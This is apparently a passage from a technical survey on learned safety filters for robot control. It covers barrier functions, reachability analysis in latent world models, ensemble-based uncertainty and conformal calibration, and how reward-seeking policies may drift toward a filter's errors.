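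A network can fit the value well and still get the slope wrong. If the learned function is the true distance $d$ in meters plus a ripple of $0.01\sin(100d)$, its value is never off by more than a centimeter, but its slope ranges from 0 to 2 when it should be 1. About 3.1 cm from the wall the slope is zero, so the filter computes no loss of distance from moving forward and allows any speed. At 1 m/s, the robot hits the wall before the filter acts again. A filter that ran continuously would slow the robot as soon as the slope recovered, so the collision requires both the slope error and the delay between filter updates.

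The dynamics model is wrong if the robot is on a floor that moves towards the wall at 0.3 m/s and the model omits this motion. At the wall, the filter limits the robot's own speed to zero, but the floor still carries the robot into the wall. The wrong braking rate in the earlier example is also an error in the dynamics.

When braking is limited, a barrier function can accept a state from which the vehicle can no longer stop in time. For example, a vehicle might brake at no more than 4 m/s², with a barrier function that requires its speed in m/s to be no more than its distance from a line in meters. With $\alpha = 10$, the filter lets a vehicle at 10 m/s coast past the 12.5 m mark, the last point from which it can stop. The filter's problem becomes infeasible only about 10.6 m from the line, where the condition starts to demand more than 4 m/s² of braking. Infeasibility does not prove that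 a violation is coming, however. A vehicle 5 m from the line at 5 m/s also faces an infeasible problem, because the condition demands 5 m/s², but full braking would stop it in 3.1 m. The filter can detect infeasibility at run time and switch to a fallback such as full braking, whereas a false acceptance gives no signal.

### Why policies end up at the edge

If the highest reward lies outside the safe set, the best safe behavior is usually to get as close to it as possible. *FAITH* tests this with a cart on a line (a double integrator). The policy controls the cart's acceleration, the safe positions run from −1 to 1, and the reward peaks at −2 and 2. A good policy drives outward and brakes at the last moment. A goal behind an obstacle has a similar effect, because the shortest path touches the obstacle. The filter limits motion towards the obstacle but not along it, so it does not discourage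 this path.

The filter also holds the system close to the limit. Whenever it corrects a proposed action, the corrected action only just meets the condition. If the policy in the wall example keeps pushing forward, the robot comes within 5 cm of the wall after 22 steps and stays there for the rest of the episode, about 89 percent of its 200 steps. If training points were spread evenly along a 5 m corridor, only 1 percent would lie in that strip.

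Driving data can be even sparser near the edge of the safe set. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) collected safe states by running a trained controller from starting points around the center of the path. They had no recorded states beyond the edge, so they drew random states and labeled each by a vote among its nearest neighbors, which makes the labels near the edge partly guesses. To estimate the rate of change of $h$ near the edge, they also had to start the simulator from states there, and one of their three simulators allowed only a small range of starting states.

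Not every reward leads a policy to the edge. If the cart's reward peaked at 0 instead, a trained policy would settle in the middle, and errors near −1 and 1 would matter only when the cart started out moving fast towards an edge. In one of the humanoid tests in *FAITH*, the robot followed walking commands near a region it had to keep out of. Without a filter, it stayed out in 80.37 percent of runs, so in most runs a filter's errors had little chance to matter.

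A designer can also make the edge less attractive by penalizing the policy for corrections. Yang and colleagues add a reward term that penalizes proposed actions that fail the barrier condition, with a further penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Task and safety are then no longer cleanly separated, and the penalty helps only where the barrier function is right, because a wrongly accepted action is not corrected and so receives no penalty.

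### Errors in a barrier learned for a self-driving controller

Qin and colleagues measured how much of a learned barrier's edge satisfies the condition. They call a function an almost-barrier function if the condition holds on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the edge's area, through which the system can leave the safe set. They trained a neural network to keep a simulated car on its path, then trained a second network as the barrier function for that controller. To check it, they divided the space around the edge into small cells and computed a lower bound on the rate of change of $h$ in each. A cell passed if the bound was positive.

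After repeated retraining on the failures, 99.05 percent of the edge passed in a simple car model without tire slip at 30 m/s, 86.4 percent in a model with slip at 10 m/s, and 91.14 percent in the racing simulator TORCS at 20 m/s. In the slip model, more than half of the first barrier's edge had violated the condition. A cell that fails the check may still be safe, because the lower bound is cautious. Passing does not guarantee safety either, because the bounds rely on dynamics estimated from samples. In the slip model and TORCS, the barrier also used only the car's distance from the path and its angle to it, with the remaining state variables filled in from similar recorded states.

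The study shows that the learned barrier has errors, but it cannot show a policy moving towards them, because the controller was finished before the barrier was learned. In TORCS, 8.86 percent of the edge failed, but this is an average, so a policy that always reaches the edge in the same place could meet a failure on every lap or never. In the two simpler models, cars driven by two standard controllers left the region that the barrier marked as safe more often than cars driven by the neural controller. The barrier describes only one controller's behavior, so this is not a defect in it, but it shows that such a certificate carries over poorly to other policies.

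### Policies that rely on the filter

Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, using an exact barrier function based on distance, and tested each policy in 1,000 random worlds. A policy trained through the filter reached the goal in 98.8 percent of them with the filter and 38.7 percent without it. A policy trained with neither the filter nor the barrier reward succeeded in 51.4 percent. The filtered policy had learned to rely on the filter to avoid obstacles, and such a policy would be exposed to any error in the filter. Adding the barrier reward during training raised the success rate without the filter to 92.7 percent.

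They also trained policies with random velocity noise, scaled to 20 percent of the top speed, which the filter's model left out. With both the filter and the barrier reward, success stayed at 99.0 percent. When the filter was removed at test time, the noise lowered success from 92.7 to 91.7 percent, and for a policy trained with the barrier reward alone, it lowered success from 91.9 to 87.6 percent. The noise therefore did no measurable harm while the filter was on. But a policy can't exploit noise that averages to zero as it could a steady drift, and the experiment contains no evidence that the policy moved towards the filter's errors.

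*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses actuator limits with a filter meant to keep a walking robot out of irrecoverable states. The filter checks current distances and also simulates a stopping maneuver. It checks that maneuver at 20 points over the next four seconds against 120 distance measurements from the robot's laser scanner, and requires the robot to end in a state where it can stay safe. It combines these conditions and the command limits into a single condition, so the correction can again be computed with a formula. The barrier is based on geometry and has no learned components.

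They trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross five maps, then ran 500 episodes on each of three new ones with progressively different obstacles. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision or a fall:

| Method | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.8% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Filter on current distance only | 31.0% | 51.6% | 66.2% |
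| SAFTER | 1.2% | 11.4% | 38.6% |
| SAFTER's filter, simplified policy training | 10.2% | 58.4% | 93.8% |

The difference between the second and third rows suggests that the simpler filter accepts many actions from which the robot cannot recover. The last row uses the same filter as the third, but the policy updates during training ignored how a change in the proposal alters the corrected action. This raised the failure rate on the hardest map from 38.6 to 93.8 percent. If the filter had no gap, the choice of policy could not make such a difference. The result is good evidence that how often the filter fails depends on the policy it filters, but it does not show that maximizing reward led the policy to the filter's errors, because Cinun and Hu varied the maps and the training method and did not track failures during optimization.

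In this experiment, removing the robot's penalty for corrections raised its success rate from 61.4 to 76.2 percent on the hardest map but lowered it from 98.8 to 95.6 percent on the easiest.

### A filter that also works when no action is safe

*FAITH* replaces the barrier function with a critic $\hat{Q}(x,u)$ that estimates the worst violation to come if the system takes action $u$ and then does its best. A positive value means that a violation will happen. A second network makes the correction in a single pass, and it learns to minimize

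$$\|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda\max\{\hat{Q}(x,u)+\delta,\,0\}$$

where $\delta$ is a margin and $\lambda$ a penalty weight that grows during training. If a safe action exists, a large $\lambda$ makes the network pick the nearest one. If none does, the same formula favors the action with the least predicted harm, so an infeasible problem needs no separate fallback. An exact minimizer would come within $D^2/\lambda$ of the least predicted harm, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two actions. For accelerations between −1 and 1 and $\lambda = 100$, that is 0.04.

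If $\hat{Q}$ changes with the action at a constant slope $s$, the formula shifts a proposal by at most $\lambda s/2$. When $\lambda$ is small, a policy could therefore get an unsafe action executed by proposing an even more extreme one.

The cart experiment shows what policies do with such weaknesses. An exact solution is available there, so the best safe return is known:

| Filter during training | Return | Safe runs |
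|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller, for comparison | −219.37 | 100% |
| Learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learned filter, frozen, with a new policy | −221.09 | 99.98% |
| Learned filter with a quarter of the final $\lambda$ | −208.23 | 0.01% |
| Barrier that ignores the acceleration limit, $\alpha = 0.5$ | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Barrier that ignores the acceleration limit, $\alpha = 3$ | −187.46 | 0% |

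The barrier in the last row allows a speed of up to three times the remaining distance. At a speed of 1, it first intervenes a third of a unit from the edge, but braking takes half a unit. The policy that trained through it earned 32 points more than the best safe controller and never had a safe run. With the weak-penalty learned filter, the policy earned 11 points more than the best safe controller and had almost no safe runs. Both results fit the earlier argument that a policy can beat the best safe return only through the filter's errors, and they are the clearest sign in these studies of policies benefiting from a flawed filter. However, the paper reports only the final policies, so we cannot tell from the table whether training increased the violations or they were there from the start.

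However, when the researchers froze the finished filter and trained a new policy through it on the same reward, they found almost no violations, even though the reward pulled the cart to the edge. On a second task, in which a simulated car circles inside a boundary, there were none. So a learned filter can be accurate enough at the edge to leave a policy little to exploit, at least on small problems and with the reward it was trained alongside. The main comparisons make every method look somewhat safer than it is, because the researchers kept the safest of three late checkpoints from each training run, which tends to discard policies that had just found an error.

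The learned filter kept a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints out of the protected region in 99.95 percent of 4,096 walking runs, or all but about two, and retained 97 percent of the unfiltered return. When the robot was also pushed at the start of each run, it stayed out in 85.45 percent of runs. Nobody knows the true safe set for this robot, so some of those violations may have been unavoidable, and the results do not show how many were false acceptances.

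### Learning the constraint on actions directly

The filter needs only $a(x)$ and $b(x)$, which divide the actions in each state into allowed and forbidden ones. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to output these two quantities without learning a barrier function. The method samples states from a set already known to be safe to stay in, tries several random actions in each state, holds each action for a short time, and labels it by whether the system leaves the set. The training loss has separate weights for unsafe actions that the network accepts and safe ones that it rejects, so the designer can penalize false acceptances more heavily.

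This removes the gradient and the dynamics model as separate sources of error. It also supplies comparisons between actions in the same state, which Bolla's critics mostly lacked. However, the network learns where the dividing line lies only from states where some sampled actions leave the set within the holding time, and with a short holding time those states form a thin band along the edge. A longer holding time widens the band and adds a margin, but it can leave no allowed action. The method also needs the safe set in advance, and finding that set is the hard part for complex robots. Lavanakul and colleagues offer a variant based on reinforcement learning that does not need the safe set in advance.

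Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, need neither a known safe set nor a dynamics model. From recorded transitions, one network learns the reachability value $V$, and another learns how fast each action changes it. The second network's output has the form

$$a(x)\cdot u - \max_{u' \in U} a(x)\cdot u' + b(x)$$

so the best available action always changes the value at the rate $b(x)$ (their $b$ is this best rate, not the threshold in the quadratic program). Because the maximum runs over the actions that the actuators can carry out, their limits are part of what the network learns. The problem is infeasible only if $b(x) + \alpha V(x)$ is negative, and the filter then takes the action that raises the estimated value fastest.

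After training, Kim and Kim ran the filter a million times on each of four simulated systems. Its optimization problem was never infeasible on three of them, but was infeasible 2,343 times on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose motion changes abruptly when its foot lands. These counts don't measure false acceptances, because a filter that overrates the value everywhere would always find an allowed action. Separate networks estimate the value and its rate of change, so the two estimates can be inconsistent, which cannot happen when the gradient comes from differentiating a single function.

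Kim and Kim also trained policies on rewards that conflict with safety. In one task, a cart balancing a double pendulum earned more reward the farther it was from the center, but the constraint capped that distance at 0.95, so the reward pushed the cart toward that limit. The policies with the filter failed less often during training and earned more reward than policies from several other methods. Kim and Kim did not check whether the remaining failures came from false acceptances or became more frequent as the policy improved.

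## Filters built on learned dynamics and world models

A barrier function needs a description of the system's state, and for some failures nobody can write one down. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of candy, the risk of a spill depends on the folds of the bag and the position of every piece, but the robot has only its camera images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces a latent safety filter for such cases. The filter does reachability analysis inside a world model, so its decisions depend on predictions that can be wrong.

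### How a latent safety filter is built

An encoder network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$. A dynamics network learns from recorded runs to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Applying it repeatedly gives an imagined rollout, a simulated run that needs neither the robot nor a physics engine. People label some of the recorded images as showing failures, such as candy on the table. A classifier trained on these labels gives each latent state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for failures.

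The classifier recognizes a spill only once it has happened. To detect states from which a spill is unavoidable, the filter uses the reachability value described earlier, with a discount factor that makes the learning converge:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z_a)\}$$

Here $\hat z_a$ is the latent state that the dynamics network predicts after action $a$. A reinforcement learning algorithm solves the equation approximately on imagined rollouts and also learns a fallback policy that seeks the highest value. At run time, the filter works like other reachability filters, but on a predicted latent state. It switches to the fallback policy unless the value of that state is above a threshold. In theory the threshold can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulation and 0.3 on a real robot to allow for errors and delays.

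The method was tested on a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a task whose exact safe set could be computed on a grid. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly classified 0.3 percent of all states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. A filter that learned from the car's true position and dynamics made slightly fewer errors in total, but it classified more unsafe states as safe (1.1 percent). The training data came from 2,000 runs of random driving, which covered the small test area well, so these are close to the best conditions a world model can have.

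For the candy task, they trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled candy. They tested the filter on a deliberately flawed policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one piece fell out.

### How one wrong prediction spreads

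The value of a state depends on the best action available there, so an overly optimistic prediction for just one action is enough to make a doomed state and the states that lead to it look safe.

Suppose a car is 3 m from a wall and moving too fast to avoid it. The margin is the distance to the wall, and the true value is negative at 3 m, 2 m and 1 m. Suppose also the dynamics network wrongly predicts that a sharp left turn at 1 m puts the car on open road, where the value is 5. Ignoring the discount, the computed value at 1 m is the smaller of 1 and 5, which is 1. At 2 m it is the smaller of 2 and 1, and at 3 m the smaller of 3 and 1, so both are also 1. A filter with a threshold of 0.4 therefore accepts the whole approach. If the fallback policy takes over at 1 m, it turns left and hits the wall.

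An error in the other direction usually does less damage. If the network wrongly predicts a crash after one safe action, the value falls only if no other action is as good. Nakamura and colleagues produced such a case by training a world model on runs in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The filter wrongly rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right.

The same researchers saw dangerous errors when they changed the candy. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in colors it had not been trained on, but not from bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold candy of a different weight. They suspect that the encoder mapped the M&M's bags to latent states close to those of familiar bags, while the dynamics network had no training data on how the M&M's bags move. The test replayed a recorded motion, so the errors came from the change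 of bag and not from a policy searching for them.

### Model exploitation

In the wall example, the fallback policy turns left because it optimizes against a model that is wrong about left turns. When an agent trains for reward inside a learned model, researchers call this model exploitation, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it an exact definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the real dynamics, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return under the learned model with the same reward function. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

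$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The better of the two policies in the model is then the worse one in reality, so an agent that trains in the model can end up with the worse policy.

The main theorem shows that exploitability is almost unavoidable. A model is exploitable whenever the set of possible policies contains some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. The only exceptions are models that give every policy the same return and models that rank all policies exactly as their real returns do. The theorem covers the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, and it still holds if the designer considers only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies.

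The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect the two returns. If the change that raises the real return fastest differs from the one that raises the model's return fastest, some change raises one return and lowers the other. A small step along that change and a small step against it give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the two directions instead agree throughout a region of policies, they agree for all policies, because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The model then ranks every pair correctly, a case the theorem excludes.

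The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and it does not apply if the agent chooses from a short, fixed list of policies. Whether a simple condition rules out exploitation in that case is an open question. The theorem also doesn't measure the size of the reversal, so a model that misjudges two nearly equal policies by a thousandth of a point counts as exploitable even though the error is too small to matter.

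For this reason, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a relaxed version that counts a reversal only if both differences exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The result depends on two quantities. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter for the return. The model error $\delta$ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed $\varepsilon$ if the effective horizon is at most

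$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 point, this safe horizon is 11 steps at an error of 1 percent and 101 steps at an error of 0.01 percent, so making the model 100 times more accurate lengthens the horizon about ninefold. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and an error of 1 percent, the bound permits a reversal of almost 50 points out of a possible 100. A two-state example reaches the bound exactly, so it is tight.

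This guarantee is hard to use for a learned world model, because $\delta$ is the worst error anywhere. In the wall example, the network puts all the probability after the left turn on the wrong state, so $\delta$ is 1 even if its other predictions are accurate. With $\delta = 1$, the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 point is 2 steps.

### When the model judges safety

The theorem is about an agent that uses the model to compare policies by their reward. With a latent safety filter, the task policy can earn its reward in the real environment, and the filter uses the model only to decide which actions to allow. A wrong ranking then matters only if it changes one of those decisions. For example, suppose the model estimates failure risks of 0.1 and 0.2 percent for two policies whose true risks are 0.2 and 0.1 percent. A filter that accepts any risk below 5 percent still correctly accepts both.

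The theorem still applies to safety if the reward is −1 for entering the failure set and 0 otherwise, and the run ends on failure. A policy's return is then minus its discounted probability of failure. The model must therefore rank some riskier policy as safer than a less risky one, unless it ranks all policies correctly by risk or gives them all the same risk. The theorem doesn't directly cover the latent filter's value, which is the worst margin along a run rather than a discounted probability of failure.

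A latent filter also does its own optimization when it takes the maximum over actions in the value equation. This maximum favors actions whose safety the model overestimates, so the filter can accept unsafe actions even if the task policy has never trained for reward. If the policy does train for reward through the filter, training also pushes it towards actions the filter wrongly accepts, as described earlier.

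The two kinds of optimization are hardest to separate when the task policy also trains inside the world model, because one wrong prediction can then make a route look both safe and profitable. Yu, Zou and colleagues study this setting in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022). Their method estimates a distribution of possible worst violations and requires a high quantile of it to stay within the limit, so states where the model's predictions vary need a larger margin. If the quantile exceeds the limit during training, a separate policy trained only for safety chooses the action. They report far fewer violations during training than other methods, with comparable returns. But an error shared by all the predictions would not change the spread of the distribution.

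Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on a policy already trained to maximize reward. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The reward included a penalty for toppling a block, but the policy still toppled one in 36 percent of 50 runs. Adding the filter reduced that rate to 20 percent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 percent. Because the policy had finished training before the filter was added, it had no chance to adapt to the filter's errors. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the policy would topple blocks if it trained with the filter in place.

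### Predicted escapes from danger

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a false escape like the one in the wall example, but in a trained world model. The model was trained on images of a car that had to avoid two regions, with little data on what happens inside one of them. When it simulated a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped from inside it to a safe position. The paper explains that generative world models tend to turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar-looking latent states. A test that looks only at the predicted state therefore finds nothing unusual, so it has to look at the current latent state and the action together.

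Their method, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of five to ten extra networks to predict the next latent state, each as a normal distribution, and measures how much the distributions disagree. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the outcome is random but the networks agree about it, and the disagreement is zero. If they predict narrow distributions in different places, they probably lack data about this step. UNISafe treats a step with a disagreement $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure by replacing the margin with

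$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. In the wall example, if the networks disagree about the left turn, the open road gets a negative margin. The values at 1 m, 2 m and 3 m then turn negative too, and the filter rejects the approach from the start.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction on held-out runs. This guarantees a limit on how often UNISafe treats familiar steps as unfamiliar, but not on how often it misses unfamiliar ones. In one test, they trained the world model on 1,000 safe runs of the simulated car and no failures. UNISafe classified 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones correctly. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognized only 43 percent of the unsafe states.

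They also tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions, including a variant that measures total variance and so mixes randomness with lack of data:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
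| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total variance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

Two filters trained with conservative losses, an approach similar to that of the pessimistic safety critics, failed in 33 and 41 percent of runs. Raising cost estimates in general was therefore less effective than identifying unfamiliar steps.

The task policy had been trained for reward with a penalty for failures, but again without the filter. The world model's 3,000 training runs came from that same policy, so its data included the kind of behavior it would have to evaluate. A policy trained through the filter could move away from that data. UNISafe would reject the unfamiliar steps if its networks disagreed about them, but Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where data is plentiful. The policy could still find those errors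 while avoiding unfamiliar regions.

A real robot replayed 50 recorded runs in which an arm had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the latent safety filter alone.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Ensemble disagreement reveals a lack of data, but it can miss changes in the dynamics where data is plentiful. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks in UNISafe's ensemble had all learned the original speed, so their disagreement score was about the same inside the zone as outside it and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed into an obstacle.

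A third filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the safety critic's estimate differs from the target that the critic was trained to match. It also failed to prevent the crash. The critic and its target both came from the wrong model, so the difference between them stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone.

The change does show up in the prediction error. At each step, Cao and Bansal measure the distance $e_t$ between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new camera image. They then replace the predicted state's value with the lowest value among all latent states within a radius $q$ of the next prediction. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like an ordinary latent filter. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, the radius expanded, and the lowest value fell below the threshold early enough for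 the fallback policy to steer the car away. The car study shows this on individual runs and gives no failure rates.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting as data arrives. It is the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the errors so far, and $\alpha_t$ changes after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

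Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$ in their robot-arm experiments, so each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. These changes balance out when one step in five is a miss. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring $\alpha_t$ to zero and the radius to its maximum. Separate calibration runs determine this maximum, $q_{\max}$, which prevents the filter from considering latent states that correspond to nothing real. The radius also starts at $q_{\max}$.

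They prove that, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps in a new run of length $T$ whose error exceeds the radius is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ are tolerances that determine $q_{\max}$. With the settings for the simulated arm, the bound is 30 percent plus $17/T$, with 95 percent confidence. In a run of 100 steps, up to 47 percent of the errors may therefore exceed the radius. The bound concerns errors in the latent state, so it doesn't limit violations, and the steps it allows to fail could be the ones just before a crash.

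The proof also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own recovery actions can break this assumption. A slippery zone would also break it if the calibration runs were recorded on a normal floor. The online adjustment's guarantee would still hold there, because it covers any sequence of errors, but the maximum radius could be too small.

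They next tested a simulated arm that picked up a globe and placed it on a shelf next to a vase that the arm could knock over. The task policy had learned from demonstrations. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a comparable success rate. They then made the model's predictions wrong by changing the time step it assumed or by delaying its camera images. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate and failed much less often than the latent safety filter and ACoFi. UNISafe failed least in this setting, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

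On a real arm, they replayed recordings of a task in which the arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. Each of the four filters handled 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes under three conditions, which makes 480 runs:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Same as the training data | All four filters rescued many of the failed runs |
| Sudden jerk that flings the tomato out | The adaptive filter and UNISafe rescued many, the other two few |
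| Camera images delayed by 10 steps | The best of the other three rescued half as many as the adaptive filter |

The adaptive filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times per second.

### Latent states that merge safe and unsafe situations

The adaptive filter can detect a problem only if the encoder captures it. If the encoder maps two different situations to the same latent state, the filter has to accept an action in both or reject it in both. Its decision can therefore be wrong for one of them even when the prediction error is zero.

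Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how often this happens. They group recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must reject at least that share of the safe steps if it is to accept no recorded unsafe step, because rejecting an unsafe step means rejecting every safe step in the same cell. A trained classifier can draw finer distinctions within a cell, but it cannot separate situations that have exactly the same latent state.

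Their test was a simulated ball in a maze, with a block that appeared in a random place in each episode. The camera images showed the block, while the ball's own position and speed did not reveal it. They compared three filters. One used the latent state of an ordinary world model, another used a world model that had also trained on safety labels, and the last had a separate encoder that trained on the labels alone. They set each filter's threshold by conformal prediction to accept 2 percent of unsafe actions. A planner then drove the ball towards a goal through each filter:

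| | World model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe only because of the block: accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions rejected | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Planner reached the goal | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had discarded information about the block, although its images showed the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent state rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, which was too conservative in the safe scene. It accepted the action in both scenes of the other 116 pairs, which was a false acceptance in the unsafe scene.

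All three filters kept the false acceptance rate within the guaranteed 2 percent, but that rate is an average over every unsafe action in the data. For actions that were dangerous only because of the block, the filter on the ordinary world model had a false acceptance rate more than seven times the target. An agent whose shortest route runs past a block would face this higher rate. The guarantee also covers only the random actions in the recorded data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending it to a planner's actions for future work, a problem related to recalibrating a filter after the policy changes.

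Without a filter, the planner also reached the goal in 72 percent of the episodes where that was possible, but it hit a wall in 37 percent of all episodes and the block in 11 percent. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6 and 1 percent. The planner seeks a goal, so this test comes closer to reward-driven behavior than replayed recordings do. However, the planner's model did not include the filter, and the planner did not learn from rejections. After each rejection, the ball braked and the planner made a new plan.

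### Changed dynamics and reward-seeking policies

These experiments differ in why the filter's model was wrong and in how the researchers chose the actions:

| Experiment | Source of the error | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, M&M's | Changed dynamics | Replayed recording |
| Nakamura and colleagues, three blocks | Imperfect learning | Policy trained for reward without the filter |
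| Seo and colleagues, stack of blocks | Missing data and imperfect learning | Policy trained for reward without the filter |
| Cao and Bansal, car | Changed dynamics | Nominal driving policy |
| Cao and Bansal, arms | Imperfect learning, changed timing, delayed images, a sudden jerk | Policy trained on demonstrations, replayed recordings |
| Mootz and colleagues, maze | Encoder that discards the block | Planner that seeks a goal |

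None of them trained a policy for reward through a fixed latent filter. Of the results here, only the exploitation theorem addresses optimization against a wrong model, and it proves that reversals exist but does not show how often training finds them.

The distinction matters especially for the adaptive filter. A slippery floor produces errors as soon as the car reaches it, which gives the filter several steps to react. A policy that trains through the filter has no reason to favor routes that give this warning. It could learn to move predictably for a while, which shrinks the radius, and then take an action whose outcome the model predicts badly. The filter would detect the error one step later, which is too late if a violation is already unavoidable.

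## Conservative margins and limits on how far the policy may move

Cao and Bansal's filter becomes stricter only after the world model has made a mistake. Designers can protect against the first mistake by making the filter intervene before the agent reaches the estimated safety limit, which leaves room for error. They can also keep the agent close to behavior that has already proved safe.

### A fixed margin in the braking example

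In the braking example, a designer who knows that the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s² can use 4 instead of 5 in the filter's formula. The latest braking point then moves from 10 m to 12.5 m before the line, which leaves just enough room to stop. But on a wet road where the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 m to stop, so braking at 12.5 m is too late.

The table shows what happens to a vehicle that waits as long as each filter allows. The times cover the last 20 m, for a vehicle that brakes just hard enough to stop at the line.

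| Rate the filter assumes | Braking starts | Brakes manage 5 m/s² | Brakes manage 4 m/s² | Brakes manage 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m before | Stops, 3.0 s | 2.5 m past the line | 6.7 m past the line |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m before | Stops, 3.25 s | Stops, 3.25 s | 4.2 m past the line |
| 3 m/s² | 16.7 m before | Stops, 3.7 s | Stops, 3.7 s | Stops, 3.7 s |

The only filter that is safe on all three roads costs 0.7 seconds on the best one, every time.

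A fixed margin in meters also becomes too small as speed rises. If the filter assumes the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² and they manage only 4, it underestimates the stopping distance at speed $v$ by $v^2/40$ meters, which is 2.5 m at 10 m/s and 10 m at 20 m/s. A 2.5 m margin is therefore enough up to 10 m/s but not at higher speeds. Rewarding a policy for arriving sooner pushes it towards the speeds that the margin doesn't cover.

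### The margin must cover the largest reachable error

Let $V(s,a)$ be the true safety value of an action, negative if the action is unsafe, and let $\hat V(s,a)$ be the filter's estimate. With a margin $m$, the filter accepts the action if $\hat V(s,a) \ge m$. An unsafe action then passes only if the estimate is more than $m$ too high, so none passes if

$$m \ge \max_{(s,a)\in R}\left[\hat V(s,a) - V(s,a)\right]$$

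where $R$ contains every pair of state and action that the agent could reach through the filter at any point in training. (This is slightly stricter than necessary, because an action whose true value is far below zero needs a larger error to pass.)

The margin has to cover the largest error, even if the average error is small. Suppose the estimate is 1 cm too high in 99.9 percent of states and 2 m too high in the rest. The average error is about 1.2 cm, but the margin has to be 2 m. In a corridor 3.5 m wide, no position is 2 m from both walls, so a filter with that margin would reject every position.

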